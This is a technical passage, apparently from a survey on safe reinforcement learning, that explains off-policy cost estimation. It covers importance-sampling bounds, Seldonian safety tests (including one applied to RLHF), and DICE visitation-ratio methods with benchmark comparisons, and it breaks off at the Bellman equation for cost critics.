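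| Method | Standard deviation of one trajectory's estimate | Standard error from 10,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory weights | 22.5 | 0.225 |
| Per-decision weights | 3.5 | 0.035 |
| Weights only up to the first harm | 1.1 | 0.011 |
| Running the target policy itself | 0.24 | 0.0024 |

With whole-trajectory weights, 10,000 recorded runs are about as informative as one run of the target policy. The effective sample size of six overstates how informative they are because it doesn't account for the tendency of runs with large weights to have high costs. Stopping the weights at the first harm does better than per-decision weighting because it leaves out choices that have no effect, but in most real problems nobody knows which choices those are. Per-decision weights help least with harm that comes late in a run, since those costs are still multiplied by nearly the full product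 of ratios.

The self-normalised version, also called weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

estimate = Σ_i w(τ_i) G_i / Σ_i w(τ_i).

This is a weighted average of recorded costs, so it can never exceed the highest of them, and a single enormous weight can no longer produce an impossible answer. The variance is usually much lower too, but the estimate is biased. With one trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is just that trajectory's cost under the data policy. The bias disappears as data accumulate, but when the effective sample size is tiny, the estimate can stay close to the data policy's cost, which in the example is far too low.

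The self-normalised estimate is biased, so a bound that assumes an unbiased estimate cannot use it directly. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020) derive a bound that controls the bias separately. It was tighter than its main competitors on synthetic and real datasets. Their setting is the contextual bandit, where the agent makes a single choice that affects no later state, so the weights do not compound. Doubly robust estimators reduce the variance by combining weights with learned predictions, and Thomas and Brunskill extend them in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*.

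### From weighted costs to an upper bound

The next step is to use another policy's data to compute a bound on the target policy's cost that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. Thomas (2015) calls this high-confidence off-policy evaluation in his doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The weighted costs are independent random numbers whose mean is the target policy's cost, so in principle any bound on the mean of such numbers will work.

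Hoeffding's inequality needs only independence and a known maximum. If no weighted cost can exceed b, then with probability at least 1 − δ

J_C(π′) ≤ mean + b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The problem is that b can be very large. In the example, a run of 20 bold steps has a weight of 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, and a weighted normalised cost of 2.4 billion. Such a run will never occur in practice, but b must be large enough to cover it. With 10,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 29 million, even though the unweighted normalised cost cannot exceed 1.

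The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the sample variance V:

J_C(π′) ≤ mean + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Here the maximum is divided by roughly n instead of √n, so its influence shrinks faster as n grows. The margin in the example is still about 2 million.

Thomas and colleagues removed the maximum from the formula by capping every weighted reward at a threshold c and applying the Bernstein inequality to the capped values. Capping never raises the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true mean. They use one-twentieth of the data to choose c, balancing the reward discarded by a low threshold against the large margin produced by a high one. They compute the bound from the rest, because choosing c on the same data would invalidate the bound.

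The bounds were compared on mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley. The data consisted of 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps each, with returns between 0 and 1. The largest possible weighted return was about 2.5 billion, but the largest observed was 316 and the mean was 0.191.

| Method | What it assumes about the weighted returns | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
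| Hoeffding | Independent, with a known maximum | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Independent, with a known maximum | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Independent, never negative, and all from the same data policy | 0.055 |
| Capped Bernstein | Independent and never negative | 0.154 |

Anderson's inequality uses the whole distribution of the sample and depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one. The capped bound, with a threshold of about 100, was best by a wide margin.

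All four are lower bounds on reward. Capping does not carry over directly to costs, because it also lowers the mean of a weighted cost and so can make an upper bound too low. Counting safety instead of harm, as above, solves this. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, also cap the weights, using data from many earlier policies. They add an allowance for the resulting bias and variance and run a trusted baseline policy whenever the pessimistic estimate is too low. Their constraint is also on reward.

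#### Approximate bounds

Even the capped bound is often too conservative for any policy to pass, so many researchers accept an approximate bound. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), describes two approximations.

Student's t-test assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which becomes accurate as the number of trajectories grows. The upper bound is the mean plus t × (standard deviation)/√n, where t is about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and a large sample. The bootstrap avoids the normality assumption by drawing a new sample of the same size from the recorded values, with replacement, computing its mean, and repeating this 2,000 times. It takes the bound from the distribution of those means, after correcting for bias and skewness. It assumes that the recorded values represent the real distribution well, including its tail.

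Thomas and colleagues tested the three approaches on artificial data with a long upper tail, using between 20 and 2,000 samples and 100,000 repetitions. For a lower bound that should fail 5 per cent of the time, the capped bound never failed. The t-test failed less than 5 per cent of the time with small samples and approached 5 per cent as they grew, while the bootstrap stayed near 5 per cent throughout. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reports that bootstrapped bounds can make data about ten times as useful as exact inequalities do.

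These results are less reassuring for safety constraints than they look. The artificial data came from a gamma distribution whose standard deviation is about 0.7 times its mean, while the standard deviation of a weighted cost in the three-state example is 86 times its mean. A sample that lacks the rare, heavily weighted trajectories also has a low mean and a small spread. This makes a lower bound on reward too cautious, as in the simulation, but makes an upper bound on cost too low. If the batch contains no harm at all, the t-test and the bootstrap both give an upper bound of zero. The bootstrap's correction for skewness doesn't help, because the bootstrap only resamples recorded trajectories.

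*Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) makes a related objection to the t-test, that the test has to estimate the variance from the same unreliable weights. The paper proposes a bound derived from Cantelli's inequality, which needs only a finite variance. The margin is the largest unweighted cost times √( (1−δ)D / (δn) ), where D is the mean squared weight. In the example D is known exactly, so an unlucky sample can't make the margin too small. With 10,000 trajectories the margin is 1.19, which is no longer absurdly large but still too large to be useful. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1.4 million trajectories.

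Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, use weighted data to build an interval that contains the total reward of a single future trajectory with a chosen probability. The method would also work for cost, and it would give more information about bad individual runs than a bound on the mean. But the weights depend on the start of the run and its total reward, and they have to be learned from data. The guaranteed probability then falls by half the average absolute error in those weights.

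### The Seldonian procedure

So far the target policy has been fixed, but in practice an algorithm searches through thousands of policies for a good one, which makes the bound unreliable. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, an algorithm tests two policies and returns one if either test succeeds. If each test wrongly passes an unsafe policy with probability δ, the chance of returning an unsafe policy can be as high as 2δ.

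Their solution is to test only one. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues later gave the name Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, to algorithms with this kind of built-in guarantee. The procedure is as follows:

1. Split the trajectories into two parts. The 2015 paper puts one-fifth in the training set and four-fifths in the test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate policy. Any method will do, but it helps to predict from the training data whether a policy would pass the test, and to choose the best-performing policy among those likely to pass.
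3. Compute the upper bound on the candidate's cost from the test set.
4. If the bound is within the limit, return the candidate. If not, return "no solution found" and keep the existing policy.

The test set plays no part in choosing the candidate, so the candidate counts as a fixed policy in the test and the bound applies to it. A bad method in step 2 makes the candidate more likely to fail the test but does not weaken the guarantee. An algorithm that always returned "no solution found" would satisfy the guarantee, so it also matters how often an algorithm finds a better policy. The definition counts "no solution found" as safe, which is only reasonable if the existing policy is safe.

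Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm safe if it uses the exact bound and semi-safe if it uses the t-test or the bootstrap. Both versions assume that the environment stays the same between data collection and use.

The 2017 paper tested the approach on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy chose how much insulin to inject before meals, and a new policy must not make dangerously low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that did, even though its reward included a penalty for low blood sugar. In 200 trials the Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy, and it could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data. These are good results on a problem that suits the method, because each day is a separate trajectory and the weights compound over only a few decisions.

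Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, apply the held-out test directly to CMDP costs. They weight each trajectory's recorded costs, compute an upper bound with the t-test, and keep the old policy if the bound is too high. With k constraints, each test uses an error probability of δ/k, so the chance of any mistake is at most δ. They tried the method on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole for 200 steps. With a badly chosen learning rate, an ordinary algorithm's cost varied widely from one update to the next, while their algorithm's cost fell steadily, with only small fluctuations. However, their algorithm tests successive candidates on the same held-out data until one passes, which brings back some of the problem of repeated testing.

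*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes two extensions of this approach. Satija and colleagues developed an offline algorithm that returns policies that, with statistical guarantees, do at least as well as the policy that collected the data on every objective of a CMDP. Chandak and colleagues allow the environment to change over time.

### A safety test for language models

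Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the Seldonian procedure to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to a prompt, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The paper's method builds on Safe RLHF, an earlier method that trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm. Safe RLHF then trains the language model to maximise the reward while keeping the average cost under a threshold τ.

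Their method, HC-RLHF, adds a safety margin and a final test. During training it requires

mean cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,

where K depends on δ, the training batch size and the size of the held-out set. The researchers scale up the usual t-test margins, by a factor of 4 for the batch and 2 for the held-out set, because training evaluates a long series of models on the same data. After training, they compute a t-test upper bound on the mean cost from held-out data and return the model only if the bound is within the threshold.

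The final test does not use importance weights. The pseudocode scores prompt-response pairs from the held-out set but does not specify where the responses come from. The proof requires the average score to equal the candidate's expected cost, and without weights this is true only if the candidate generated the responses. The test therefore needs fresh responses from the candidate to the held-out prompts.

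Scoring fresh responses avoids the problem of compounding weights. A response may contain hundreds of words, each a choice with its own weight, so reweighting old responses would work only for the smallest changes to the model. Fresh responses are easy to generate, and a harmful one does no damage if it is only scored by the cost model, whereas a robot arm can do damage while its new policy is being tested. With unweighted scores and 4,000 held-out examples, the t-test's assumption that the sample mean is normally distributed is also reasonable.

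In the main test of the guarantee, the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters 30 times, each time on 1,000 examples resampled from their data, with δ = 0.1. None of the 30 models was unsafe. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, 30 independent trials would all succeed about 4 per cent of the time, so the result is just strong enough to support the claim. However, trials that resample the same data are not fully independent. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that the cautious training worked, but not that the test would catch an unsafe model.

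A second experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 72,000 training examples, with one trial at each of five thresholds from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five thresholds, and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4o mini then compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. It preferred HC-RLHF's for harmlessness in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29. It also preferred HC-RLHF's for helpfulness, by 55 to 30, so the extra caution did not make the model less helpful by this measure.

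The guarantee covers the average score from the learned cost model, so if the cost model misses some kind of harm, the test will too. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the held-out ones, and Chittepu and colleagues mention that people may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

### Choosing how far to depart from a safe policy

A Seldonian test gives a yes or no to one candidate. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the data to decide how much of a new policy's behaviour to allow. They start with a reference policy π₀ whose expected loss is already within the user's tolerance α, and a new policy π₁ that performs better but may be unsafe. The loss can be any bounded measure of harm, such as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. They then define a family of policies between the two:

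π_β(a | x) is proportional to min( π₁(a | x), β × π₀(a | x) ),

where x is the context, such as a user's question. No action may become more than β times as likely as it was under the safe policy, before rescaling to make the probabilities add up to one. For a single choice in the three-state example, with a safe boldness of 0.1 and a new boldness of 0.3, a β of 2 caps the bold action at 0.2. The careful action keeps its 0.7, and rescaling gives a boldness of 0.22. With β at 3 or more the new policy is unchanged, and at 0.78 the result is the safe policy.

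The algorithm chooses β by raising it from a very low value. At each value, it reweights the losses recorded under earlier policies to estimate the loss of π_β. It includes an imaginary data point with the worst possible loss and the largest plausible weight, to allow for the action not yet taken. It stops when the weighted average exceeds α and uses the last value of β for which it didn't. This is a form of conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from held-out examples without assuming a particular distribution.

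The agent can sample from π_β without retraining. When β is small, it draws an action from the safe policy and accepts it with probability min(1, π₁/(βπ₀)), drawing again if it rejects the action. When β is large, drawing from the new policy and rejecting some of the actions that exceed the cap is more efficient.

The guarantee is that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration example were different. Because the theory covers the choice of β, searching through many values does not invalidate it. But the guarantee is an average over contexts and over possible calibration datasets. An unlucky dataset can lead to a policy whose risk is above α, as long as others make up for it. A Seldonian guarantee limits how often that happens and usually needs a more conservative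 bound to do so.

The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute, so Prinster and colleagues treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples. The method still kept violations near the chosen level in their experiments. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80 per cent of its proposals soon broke the feasibility rules. Moderate control, with α above 0.6, slightly improved the best results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences.

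A tolerance of 60 per cent makes sense for wasted attempts but not for injuries. A more basic problem for CMDPs is that the method assumes the distribution of contexts stays the same, whereas an agent's actions change the states it meets next. Treating an entire trajectory as a single action and capping its total weight would not prevent harm, because the agent could reject a trajectory only after running it.

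## Estimating how often the new policy visits each state

Trajectory weights compound because they include a factor for every action in a run. But the harm at a step depends only on the state and action at that step, so earlier actions matter only through the state they led to. If two runs reach the exposed state by different routes, a given policy has the same chance of causing harm from there in both.

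One weight per state is therefore enough. The normalised cost of the target policy π′ is an average over its state-visitation distribution. Multiplying and dividing by d^D(s), the share of state s in the data, turns it into an average over the data:

normalised J_C(π′) = Σ_s d^D(s) × [ d^π′(s) / d^D(s) ] × Σ_a π′(a | s) C(s, a).

The factor in square brackets is the visitation ratio. The method is called marginalised importance sampling because the ratio averages over all the histories that lead to a state. *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a way to avoid the "curse of horizon", the exponential growth of variance with trajectory length. The phrase comes from earlier work, including *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Li and co-authors, 2018).

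In the three-state example, the ratios are 0.59, 1.76 and 5.27. Their mean square over the data policy's visitation is about 2.45, so 10,000 independently drawn states give about as precise an estimate as 4,100 unweighted ones. This mean square does not depend on trajectory length, whereas the mean squared trajectory weight was already 1,560 after 20 choices.

We don't know the ratios, because visitation depends on the environment's unknown transition probabilities. In the example, the ratio for the harmed state is the target policy's cost, 0.365, divided by the data policy's cost, 0.069, so knowing the ratio amounts to knowing the cost we want to estimate. The method is useful only if we can learn the ratios more accurately than we could estimate the cost with trajectory weights.

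### The flow equation

Learning them is possible because visitation has to balance. Start from the definition of d^π′ and separate out the first step, where p₀(s′) is the probability that a run starts in s′:

d^π′(s′) = (1−γ) p₀(s′) + (1−γ) Σ_{t≥1} γ^t P(s_t = s′ | π′).

An agent that is in s′ at step t was in some state s one step earlier, took some action a there, and moved to s′. So P(s_t = s′ | π′) is the sum over s and a of P(s_{t−1} = s | π′) × π′(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a). Substituting this and taking out one factor of γ leaves d^π′(s) inside the sum:

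d^π′(s′) = (1−γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ_s Σ_a d^π′(s) π′(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

This is the flow equation. The time spent in a state comes from runs that start there and from moves into it. Each state has one such equation, and together they determine the whole distribution. The earlier balances that gave the example's visitation shares are special cases.

The equation involves only single transitions, so we can use it to combine pieces of different runs. Suppose the data policy produces a hundred runs of 20 steps. About 16 of the runs reach harm, but the batch almost certainly contains every transition that the example allows. If we know that each action always has the same result, seeing each transition once is enough to write the target policy's flow equations and solve them exactly. By comparison, per-decision weights still had a standard error of 0.035 after 10,000 runs.

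Real problems are harder because transitions are usually random and there are too many states to list. Unlike trajectory weights, the flow equation also assumes that the recorded state includes everything that affects what happens next. If the state leaves out the wear on a robot's brakes, for example, transitions from different runs can't be validly combined.

Early methods trained a network to satisfy the flow equation directly. The equation requires the ratio at s′ to match an average, over the recorded transitions into s′, of the previous state's ratio times the weight of the action taken there. Nachum and colleagues point out that this approach requires a single, known data policy, and that the action weights can still vary a lot. *AVG-DICE* (Che, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also identifies a statistical problem. The training loss squares an average over previous states, and estimating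 that square without bias generally takes two independent samples.

### DualDICE

DualDICE needs only recorded transitions, a sample of starting states and the target policy. (DICE stands for distribution correction estimation.) The data may come from several policies, all of them unknown. The method estimates the ratio for states and actions together,

ω(s, a) = d^π′(s, a) / d^D(s, a), where d^π′(s, a) = d^π′(s) π′(a | s).

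The derivation starts from a simple fact: ½mx² − nx is smallest at x = n/m. Let m be d^D(s, a) and n be d^π′(s, a), and add up over all states and actions. The function x that minimises

½ E_D[ x(s, a)² ] − E_π′[ x(s, a) ]

is then ω. Here E_D is an average over the data, and E_π′ is an average over the target policy's visitation. The data supply the first average, but nobody has samples for the second.

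Nachum and colleagues remove the second average by a change of variables. Treat x as if it were a cost, and let ν(s, a) be its expected discounted sum when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the target policy afterwards. Then

x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is an action that the target policy chooses there. An average over visitation is (1−γ) times an expected discounted sum, as it was for cost, so E_π′[x(s, a)] = (1−γ) E[ν(s₀, a₀)]. That needs only starting states and the actions the target policy would take in them. The objective becomes

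½ E_D[ (ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)])² ] − (1−γ) E[ν(s₀, a₀)],

and the search is now over ν instead of x.

One obstacle remains. The square contains an average over next states, but a dataset usually has one next state for each recorded action. Squaring a single sample would add the randomness of the transition to the result and bias it. DualDICE avoids this with the identity ½y² = max_ζ (yζ − ½ζ²), in which the maximum is at ζ = y. Giving every state and action its own ζ leads to the final problem:

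min_ν max_ζ E_D[ (ν(s, a) − γν(s′, a′)) ζ(s, a) − ½ζ(s, a)² ] − (1−γ) E[ν(s₀, a₀)].

The next state now appears outside any square, so single transitions give unbiased estimates of the objective. At the solution, ζ equals the ratio ω. In practice, ν and ζ are neural networks, and training adjusts one to lower the objective and the other to raise it. The expected cost is then the average of ζ(s, a) × C(s, a) over the data. None of these steps uses the data policy's action probabilities.

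The objective's minimum is minus half the mean squared ratio, so minimizing it also gives an idea of how much precision the reweighting loses. In the example, the mean squared ratio is 3.54 with actions included.

The method requires the data to include every state and action that the target policy would reach, and the ratios must have a finite maximum. Under these and some milder conditions, Nachum and colleagues bound the mean squared error by the sum of three terms. The first comes from the networks' inability to represent the true functions, and the second from imperfect optimisation. Only the third shrinks with more data, at a rate of 1/√N for N transitions. More flexible networks represent the functions better, but the error from optimising them is hard to determine.

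DualDICE avoids the very large variance of trajectory weights but introduces a bias of unknown size. The bias is a problem when checking a safety constraint, because most of the confidence bounds for trajectory weights assume an unbiased estimate.

Nachum and colleagues compared DualDICE with an older method that trains on the flow equation directly. On Taxi, a small problem where they could solve for both methods' ratios exactly, the two did about equally well. On Cartpole and Reacher, two control tasks that need neural networks, DualDICE gave good estimates, which became more accurate as the data policy got closer to the target. The older method had high variance on both tasks and learned nothing useful on Reacher. Replacing the square in DualDICE's penalty with a power of 3/2, which the theory allows, worked best in their tests.

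### Learning the ratios by regression

Training two networks against each other can be unstable. Che and colleagues use ordinary regression instead. For every recorded visit to a state, they compute the label

γ^t × w₀w₁…w_{t−1},

where t is the step of the visit and the other factors are the weights of the actions that led there. They average the labels of all visits to the state and multiply by (1−γ) and by the mean length of the trajectories. As the data grow, the result converges to the visitation ratio. When there are too many states for separate averages, a network learns to predict the label from the state. A penalty keeps the predicted ratios close to an average of one over the data, as the true ratios must be.

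The labels contain the products of action weights that visitation ratios were meant to avoid, and computing them requires the data policy's action probabilities. If the labels are averaged exactly for each state, the estimate for a cost that depends only on the state equals the per-decision importance sampling estimate, so it has the same variance. Any improvement has to come from the network pooling visits to similar states. Discounting slows the growth of the labels, but in the three-state example the mean squared label still grows by a factor of 0.81 × 1.444 = 1.17 at each step.

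In experiments on classic control problems and simulated robots, AVG-DICE had the smallest error on most tasks and was about as good as its competitors on the others. Most of the other ratio estimators did worse than off-policy temporal-difference learning, even though they are designed to correct the state distribution and temporal-difference learning fits a value function without that correction. Only SR-DICE, which first learns features that predict future states, did about as well as temporal-difference learning.

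The test used 4,000 transitions in runs of 100 steps, with γ = 0.95. Che and colleagues had tuned AVG-DICE for these settings, while most of the other methods kept their published settings. When the discount factor changed, AVG-DICE no longer performed best, and both SR-DICE and temporal-difference learning did better. Its error also rose on three of the robots when the runs were 200 steps long. Che and colleagues suggest that the labels late in a long run are too small to learn from, or that 4,000 transitions contain too few separate runs at that length. Without the penalty on the average ratio, the network learned only on CartPole.

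Che and colleagues recommend retuning the method for each discount factor. But they tuned it by picking the settings with the smallest error in the estimated return, which can only be measured if the true return is known. Someone checking a safety constraint on old data does not know the new policy's true cost, so they could not tune the method this way.

### One set of ratios for reward and cost

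The visitation ratios ω do not depend on the quantity being averaged, so the same ω gives the normalised reward as E_D[ω(s, a) R(s, a)] and the normalised cost as E_D[ω(s, a) C(s, a)]. A second or third safety constraint would need no further training, whereas methods based on value functions need a separate value function for each cost.

Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, use this to find a policy for a CMDP from a fixed dataset. Instead of choosing a policy and then estimating its visitation, they choose the visitation distribution d(s, a) directly:

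maximise Σ d(s, a) R(s, a) − α E_D[ f( d(s, a)/d^D(s, a) ) ]

subject to Σ d(s, a) C(s, a) ≤ (1−γ)κ and the flow equation in every state.

The flow equations ensure that some policy has this visitation. The function f penalises ratios far from 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the problem is the classical linear programme for CMDPs, because the reward, cost and flow equations are all linear in d.

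The next step attaches a price, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint. Let λ be the price of cost and ν(s) the price for the flow equation in state s, and define

e(s, a) = R(s, a) − λC(s, a) + γ E[ν(s′)] − ν(s).

This works like an advantage for reward, minus a charge of λ for each unit of cost. For any given prices, the best ratios have an explicit formula. With f(x) = ½(x−1)², for example, it is

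ω(s, a) = max( 0, 1 + e(s, a)/α ).

Good actions therefore get more weight than they have in the data, and actions with e below −α get none. This leaves a single convex minimisation over ν and λ. The multiplier λ works like the running penalty in a Lagrangian method, except that it is adjusted using an estimated cost instead of a measured one. COptiDICE then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by its ratio. The usual alternative trains a policy, value functions and λ together, which can be very unstable.

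### Allowing for error in the cost estimate

The policies produced by this basic form of the method often exceeded the cost limit when Lee and colleagues ran them. The researchers explain that errors in the cost estimate are more harmful than errors in the reward estimate, because an inaccurate reward estimate can still rank the actions correctly, but the estimated cost itself is compared with the limit.

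They therefore use a deliberately high estimate of cost. Holding the ratios fixed, they look for the reweighting of the recorded samples that gives the highest cost. The reweighted data must stay within a KL divergence of ε from the original data and still satisfy the flow equation with the same ratios. This problem also reduces to a minimisation that needs only the recorded samples. A larger ε gives a higher cost estimate and a more cautious policy.

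CoinDICE, an earlier method, solves a similar problem for a fixed target policy. Its result is a valid upper confidence bound in the limit of large datasets, for a suitable ε that shrinks as 1/N. COptiDICE saves computation by not re-estimating the ratios and treats ε as a setting to choose, so its upper estimate has no stated confidence level. Like the bootstrap's bound, this estimate is zero if the data contain no harm.

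Lee and colleagues first tested the method on 10,000 randomly generated CMDPs with a cost limit of 0.1. When the data policy had a cost of 0.09, the basic version and the other cautious methods improved on its reward and kept costs lower than a method that fitted a model to the data and optimised against it. Full COptiDICE, which uses the upper estimate, was the strictest. Keeping a new policy close to the data does not make it safe if the data policy itself is unsafe. When the data policy had a cost of 0.11, only full COptiDICE generally met the limit, and every other method clearly broke it.

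The pattern was similar on simulated robots. With datasets in which 80 per cent of the trajectories met the constraint, the basic version frequently broke the limit, while the full version did so less often and earned much more reward than plain imitation. On the random CMDPs, however, full COptiDICE gave up reward to keep its cost down when it had very few trajectories.

### Corrections for actions but not for states

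OptiDICE, the unconstrained method on which COptiDICE builds, performs poorly on large problems with continuous states and actions. Researchers improved it with a shortcut called a semi-gradient. In *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) study a simple version, SemiDICE. Its normalised scores average 75 across nine datasets from simulated robots, compared with 49 for OptiDICE. But they found that the shortcut makes the cost estimates invalid.

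Training adjusts the function ν. Raising ν(s) lowers e for the actions taken in s and raises e for the actions that lead into s. A semi-gradient update leaves out the second effect, which makes training more stable. SemiDICE also replaces the starting states in the objective with states from the data.

The ignored effect is what enforces the flow equation. With the full gradient, ν(s) stops changing when

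Σ_a d^D(s, a) ω(s, a) = (1−γ) p₀(s) + γ × (reweighted flow into s).

With the semi-gradient, it stops changing when

Σ_a π(a | s) ω(s, a) = 1,

where π is the data policy. Nothing in this condition connects one state to another. It only makes the values of π(a | s) ω(s, a) in each state add up to one, so that they are the action probabilities of a new policy. The learned ω is then the ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the old policy's. It contains no correction for how often the new policy visits the state.

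In the three-state example, this correction is 3 for a bold step and 0.78 for a careful one, in every state. Its average over the data policy's actions in the harmed state is 1, so the estimated cost is 0.069, the data policy's own cost, and would be the same for any target policy. CPO's surrogate also takes its states from the data, but it accounts for later harm through the advantages and gives 0.316, much closer to the true 0.365. With a cost limit of 0.33, an algorithm relying on the semi-gradient estimate would never increase the penalty weight on cost.

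The error is easy to miss because the learned policy can still be good. Weighted imitation depends only on the relative weights of the actions within each state, which this correction supplies. The correction also has an advantage over true visitation ratios. OptiDICE can give zero weight to every recorded action in a state, which leaves the policy undefined there, but this cannot happen if the weights in each state average one. SemiDICE would therefore score better on a benchmark that measures only reward, and the benchmark would not reveal that its cost estimates are wrong.

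Kim and colleagues found related problems in two published methods. The f-DVL method returns the action correction multiplied by a constant, and ODICE generally returns neither a valid action correction nor a valid visitation ratio.

### Restoring the state correction

Kim and colleagues' own algorithm, CORSDICE, keeps SemiDICE for choosing actions and calculates the state correction separately. Write ω(a | s) for the action correction and ω(s) for the missing state ratio. The flow equation becomes

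ω(s′) d^D(s′) = (1−γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ_s Σ_a d^D(s, a) ω(s) ω(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

There is one equation and one unknown for each state, so the equations determine ω(s) completely. The method solves them from samples by adding a convex penalty on ω(s), which turns the problem into a convex minimisation. The penalty doesn't change the answer because the equations have only one solution. The new objective applies a curved function to an average, much like the square in DualDICE. In this method, an additional network learns to predict that average.

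Each round of training has four steps:

1. Update SemiDICE using the penalised reward R − λC, which gives ω(a | s).
2. Update the state correction ω(s) for the resulting policy.
3. Estimate the cost as the data average of ω(s) ω(a | s) C(s, a), and use the estimate to adjust λ.
4. Train the policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighted by ω(a | s).

For the target policy in the example, an exact version of step 2 would give the harmed state a ratio of 5.27 and raise the cost estimate from 0.069 to 0.365.

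Kim and colleagues first checked the correction on 300 small random problems, where they could directly measure how far each method was from satisfying the flow equation. Only OptiDICE and the corrected SemiDICE satisfied it. The researchers then estimated the returns of SemiDICE policies on three simulated robots and compared the estimates with the returns from running them. The table gives the root mean squared errors. IHOPE is the method from Liu and colleagues' 2018 paper.

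| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiDICE, action correction only | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| SemiDICE with the state correction | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |
| IHOPE | 78.6 | 57.9 | 90.0 |

The state correction reduced the error by a factor of three to twelve. DualDICE, although valid in theory, was less accurate than the uncorrected estimate on HalfCheetah. Kim and colleagues attribute part of their method's advantage to using only recorded actions, whereas DualDICE must evaluate its networks on actions that may not be in the data. All these errors are for reward. The same ratios also estimate cost, but if a cost occurs in only a few states, its estimate depends on the ratios for those states, which may be inaccurate even when the error in the return is small.

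#### The DSRL benchmark

DSRL is a collection of datasets for learning safe policies offline. Kim and colleagues used 38 of its tasks, from two suites of simulated robots and a driving simulator. They divided each policy's cost by the limit, so a value below 1 means the policy met the constraint, and averaged over three limits. The table compares CORSDICE with COptiDICE and with plain imitation of the safe trajectories in the data. Each cell gives the average normalised reward, then the average normalised cost.

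| Suite | CORSDICE | COptiDICE | Imitating safe trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | 0.40 / 0.71 | 0.48 / 1.78 | 0.35 / 0.68 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) | 0.54 / 0.77 | 0.59 / 1.47 | 0.49 / 0.84 |
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 0.62 / 0.85 | 0.73 / 1.58 | 0.45 / 0.18 |

CORSDICE was the only method with a cost below 1 on every task. COptiDICE exceeded the limit on 25 of the 38 tasks, but Kim and colleagues describe it without the upper cost estimate, so the comparison may understate how well the more cautious version performs. Imitating safe trajectories was a strong baseline that exceeded the limit on only eight tasks. Its average reward was lower than CORSDICE's by 0.05 on each of the robot suites and by 0.17 on MetaDrive.

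The researchers also combined CORSDICE with a diffusion model, a more flexible kind of policy network, and tested it on 26 tasks with tighter limits. Both this combination and FISOR, another diffusion-based method, met the constraint on all 26. FISOR's reward was slightly higher on Safety-Gymnasium (0.30 against 0.29) but lower on Bullet Safety Gym (0.39 against 0.47) and MetaDrive (0.36 against 0.43).

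These results are weaker evidence about the cost estimates than they seem. In the main comparison, Kim and colleagues tried several settings for every method, ran the trained policies in the simulator, and reported the highest reward among those that proved safe. CORSDICE therefore had at least one safe setting for each task, but they used the simulator to find it. Someone with only the recorded data would have to choose a setting using the estimated cost.

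Kim and colleagues also had to approximate the cost limit, because CORSDICE constrains the discounted cost while DSRL counts an episode's total cost without discounting. They convert the total limit into a discounted one by assuming that the cost is the same at every step. If most of the cost comes late in an episode, as it can when a policy takes time to reach dangerous states, the policy can meet the discounted limit and still exceed the total one.

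## Learning to predict cost

Visitation ratios are used to estimate how often the target policy reaches harm from its starting states. A cost critic instead predicts how much cost will follow from each state and action. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state s and following the target policy π′ from then on. Its average over the target policy's actions is V(s) = Σ_a π′(a | s) Q(s, a), and the expected cost J_C(π′) is the average of V over starting states.

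Q satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits future cost into the cost of the current step and the cost of everything after it:

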